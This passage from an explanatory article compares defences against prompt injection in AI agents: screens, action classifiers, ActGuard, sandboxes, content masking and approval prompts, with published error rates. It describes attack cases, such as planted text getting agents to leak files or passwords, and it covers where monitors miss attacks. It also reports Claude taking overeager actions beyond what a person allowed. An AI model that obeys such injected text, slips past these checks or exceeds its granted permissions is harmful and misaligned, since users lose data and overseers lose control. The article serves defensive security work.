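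Most user requests are short, so showing them to the screen adds little processing, but showing it the whole conversation adds much more. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. A screen that reads only the new material processes 400,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the full history each time processes about 40 million, although software can often reuse part of the work. The history also contains everything the agent has already read, so an attack that got past the screen earlier has another chance to influence the screen.

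In the hardest cases, a screening model can't identify an attack just by comparing the content with the user's request. OpenAI's fake restructuring email matched what the user had asked for, so a screening model would have to check it against private records such as the user's calendar. Few users would expect a safety check to read those records, and attackers could steal any copies made of them.

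When an outside security firm provides the screen, that firm also sees the data being screened, unless the developer can run the screen on its own computers, as with an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. No additional company sees the data if the company that runs the agent also runs the screen.

The records that a screen produces are a separate problem, because they can include many pages that contain no attack. To build BrowseSafe++, Zhang and colleagues drew on pages that a working browser agent had read for its users over about a year. They kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's screen had flagged and added others that matched suspicious phrases. When three large models reviewed the collection, only 5.3% of the distinct pages met the test for containing an injection. Most of the pages therefore came from people whose agents had probably not met an attack.

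The researchers used a model to mask personal information, replaced names and addresses with invented ones, and had people check about a tenth of the rewritten pages. That is a lot of work to protect only what was on the pages. If the screen had also read each user's request and calendar, the records of its false alarms could have included those too.

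## What protects the agent when the screen misses something?

Suppose the screen passes the forum thread, and the rogue reply persuades the coding agent to send the project's files to a stranger. The agent still has to issue a command to send them. Another model or the programmer can reject that command, or the operating system can block the connection. All three safeguards can work even if nobody recognises the reply as an attack, but only the operating system's rule is unaffected by how persuasive the reply is.

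### Checking the action instead of the page

A model that checks actions can make mistakes too, and an attacker might try to fool it. Google and Anthropic make the checker harder to fool by keeping web content away from it. In Chrome, the User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the main model's proposed action and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

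Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. He says web content can't poison the critic directly. It could still influence the critic indirectly, because the model that proposes the action has read the page. Parker gives no error rates.

Claude Code checks the agent's actions with a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool outputs, which may contain an attack, and the agent's own explanations, which may contain a persuasive excuse. In an example from Anthropic, a file tells the agent to post a project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier can recognize the problem without reading the file, because nothing in the user's request justifies sending passwords to a stranger.

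The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to install tzdata, the name could have come from the error message or the forum thread, or the agent could have made it up. A malicious package with a similar name might look just as reasonable. The classifier also doesn't review edits to project files, which the programmer can inspect later in the version history.

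The check has two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
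| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 overeager actions, Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had allowed. None of them were injections, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The data leaks were artificial attempts to send out sensitive information, many of them disguised. They are closer to what an attacker might want, but they don't show how often an injection would get past the whole system.

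In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. An order to send files to a stranger may be easier to catch because nothing in the user's messages supports it, but an attacker could choose an action that resembles what the user asked for.

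Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a classifier that checks 200 harmless actions in a long session has a 55% chance of blocking at least one by mistake, assuming its errors are independent. Claude Code therefore gives the agent the reason for a block and lets it try something else. It stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

#### Later tests of auto mode

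Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The company also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

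Another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned is only weak evidence that auto mode stops injections. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without the safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

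The same evaluation gives better evidence for a rival product. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may differ.

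#### Using the action to find the attack

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, describe an action check that does read untrusted content, but only the parts that seem to have influenced the action. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools it may need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard looks for a passage that might explain the change. It removes likely passages one at a time and uses a small language model to measure the effect:

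Δ(s) = [L(f) − L₋s(f)] − [L(g) − L₋s(g)]

Here s is the passage, f is the tool the agent chose, and g is the most plausible of the tools it had predicted. L is the log probability the small model assigns to a tool, adjusted for the length of the tool's name, and L₋s is the same value without the passage. A positive score means the passage pushed the choice towards the unexpected tool.

An attack can also leave the tool unchanged and alter a detail, such as the address on an email. ActGuard therefore searches earlier tool outputs for the source of such details. Another model, the verifier, reads the suspicious passages alongside the user's request. The software blanks out any that the verifier flags as malicious, and the agent plans the step again.

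The researchers tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with long tasks in which some instructions from third parties are legitimate. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 51.07% to 2.14%. The agent completed 47.5% of its tasks under attack, up from 35.4%, but the average time per task rose from 54 seconds to 106. On one part of the benchmark, removing the search for altered details raised the attack success rate from 3% to 24.5%, so an action check that only verifies that the agent is using the right kind of tool would probably miss many attacks.

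ActGuard still relies partly on recognising bad content, because the verifier can approve a passage it should have removed. Adding instructions for the verifier to approve the passage didn't raise the attack success rate. That is encouraging, but a false statement that looks like ordinary advice would be a harder test.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage even when every model involved has been fooled.

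#### Websites and links

Chrome's limits apply to origins, which are roughly websites. In the full design, the browser keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a grocery shop. If the recipe page contains an instruction to open the user's email, the browser blocks the agent from doing so, because the email site is unrelated to the task and is on neither list. The limits help less if the attack is in a review on the grocery site, where the agent needs to click and type to place the order.

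The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps decide what goes on them. Before the agent can visit a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether the origin is relevant, again without reading web content. If that model wrongly approves the email site, the browser lets the agent in. The guarantee therefore covers only origins the model left off the lists.

Before an agent opens a web address, OpenAI's link check compares it with an index of public ones. OpenAI says the check is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The agent could still leak the data through a form or an email. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by its model to known public ones.

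To cover other routes, OpenAI looks for places where an attacker could influence the use of a dangerous capability, such as sending a message. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either blocks it or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Apps that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that asks for consent when it detects unexpected communication.

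#### Sandboxes

A sandbox applies similar limits to programs on a computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that the operating system enforces. The user chooses which folders and network hosts the agent's shell commands can reach, and the same limits apply to any program those commands start. A programmer could allow the official Python package index so that the agent can install tzdata, but connections to the stranger's server would still fail.

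This sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent more tools) and hooks (actions that run automatically at set points). The sandbox would not restrict an attack that works through one of these.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi inside a separate Linux sandbox. The commands can reach only the folders and hosts that the user allows. Willison built the prototypes partly for smaller, less capable models, which is sensible because the sandbox's limits don't depend on the model's judgment.

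Even a perfectly enforced sandbox has to contain whatever the agent is working on. The programmer's private photos are safe in a folder the agent can't open, but malicious code could damage the project's files or send them out through an allowed host that accepts uploads.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

Another option is to stop the agent from reading strangers' text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies Willison's two-model idea to ordinary web pages. The website's owner labels the parts that other people can write, such as reviews and comments, and software replaces them with placeholders before the agent sees the page.

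If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. The allowed types are yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from up to ten options. The software discards any answer of the wrong type, so an instruction to visit another website can't get back to the agent. This protects the agent's plan from planted commands even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model.

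The guarantee assumes that the site's owner is honest and has labelled every untrusted part correctly, and that no flaw in the site lets an attacker's text escape from its labelled area. In a small test with 12 attack goals on GitLab, a site for managing code, 17% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded with masking. When the researchers mislabelled the one element that contained the attacks, 6% succeeded even with masking.

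Few owners provide such labels, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer them from the structure of pages with all the text removed. It missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Masking based on inferred labels is therefore a useful defence but no longer a guaranteed one.

#### What masking costs

On ten websites built for the study, agents completed as many tasks with masking as without it. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with masking, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to process. On GitLab, masking made 4 of 41 types of task impossible because they required text, such as a contributor's name or email address, that doesn't fit any of the permitted answer types. Letting a user approve the text first restored the agents' full success rate, but it makes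 the user responsible for spotting an attack.

Masking would be more awkward for the agent with the Windows crash, since strangers wrote nearly everything useful in the forum thread. The agent could ask whether a reply recommends tzdata only if it already suspected that tzdata was the answer. Otherwise, the programmer would have to approve the advice.

Stricter isolation can be unusable when a task changes along the way. In the ActGuard tests, Google DeepMind's two-model system, CaMeL, let no attacks through on AgentDyn, but the agent completed none of its tasks under attack.

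Masking doesn't prevent false answers either. If an agent asks whether a hidden project name is the one its user wants, an attacker who controls the quarantined model can make that model answer yes, and the agent then carries out a legitimate task on the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest limiting this with action checks and user confirmations. Even a design with a formal guarantee therefore needs additional defences that don't have one.

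### Asking the user

Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent will "try to" pause, because a model may have to detect that the agent is about to buy or send something. If the model misses this, Chrome won't ask the user, who then has no chance to refuse.

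People also approve most permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. To compare people with auto mode, the company replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

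The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so auto mode's 89% may not carry over to injected requests for something more ordinary.

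Asking the user for approval less often might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They presumably reject some plans because of quality, not safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans before answering.

### Is a screen a security boundary?

A security boundary is a limit that holds whatever an attacker writes. Willison argues that a model can't provide one because its behaviour isn't deterministic. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but says it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He also doubts that any version of it could stop a malicious package if installing the package looks like a normal step in testing a project. He wants more independent tests, and would prefer agents without access to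 data or tools that could cause harm.

Companies that use screens mostly present them as one layer among several. Parker calls Chrome's classifier valuable but says it can't flag everything that might influence the model. OpenAI expects some attacks to succeed, so it tries to limit the damage they do. Anthropic argues that even an imperfect action classifier can make agents much safer than no checks at all, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

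Anthropic's staff have sometimes sounded more confident. Cat Wu said the company had mitigated pretty much every attack, and Willison quotes Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar as saying that Anthropic should have titled its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out.

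Later that month, a security researcher showed that a web page could lead Claude Code in auto mode to run untrusted code, and Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). According to Crosley's personal blog post, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and said the real boundary was isolation by the operating system and control of network access. Crosley adds that this attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict their result of zero successes.

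Anthropic and Willison largely agree on the definition but differ over what users should get by default. Willison wants coding agents to start in a robust sandbox, while Anthropic chose auto mode, which needs much less configuration. Anthropic's usage figures support its choice. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and for those users the realistic alternative to auto mode may be no protection.

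That argument is strongest for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because accidents don't adapt to the classifier. It is weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. After the August report, Willison endorsed the researcher's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys out of reach. A programmer who does this can still leave auto mode on to protect the project files that the sandbox has to expose.
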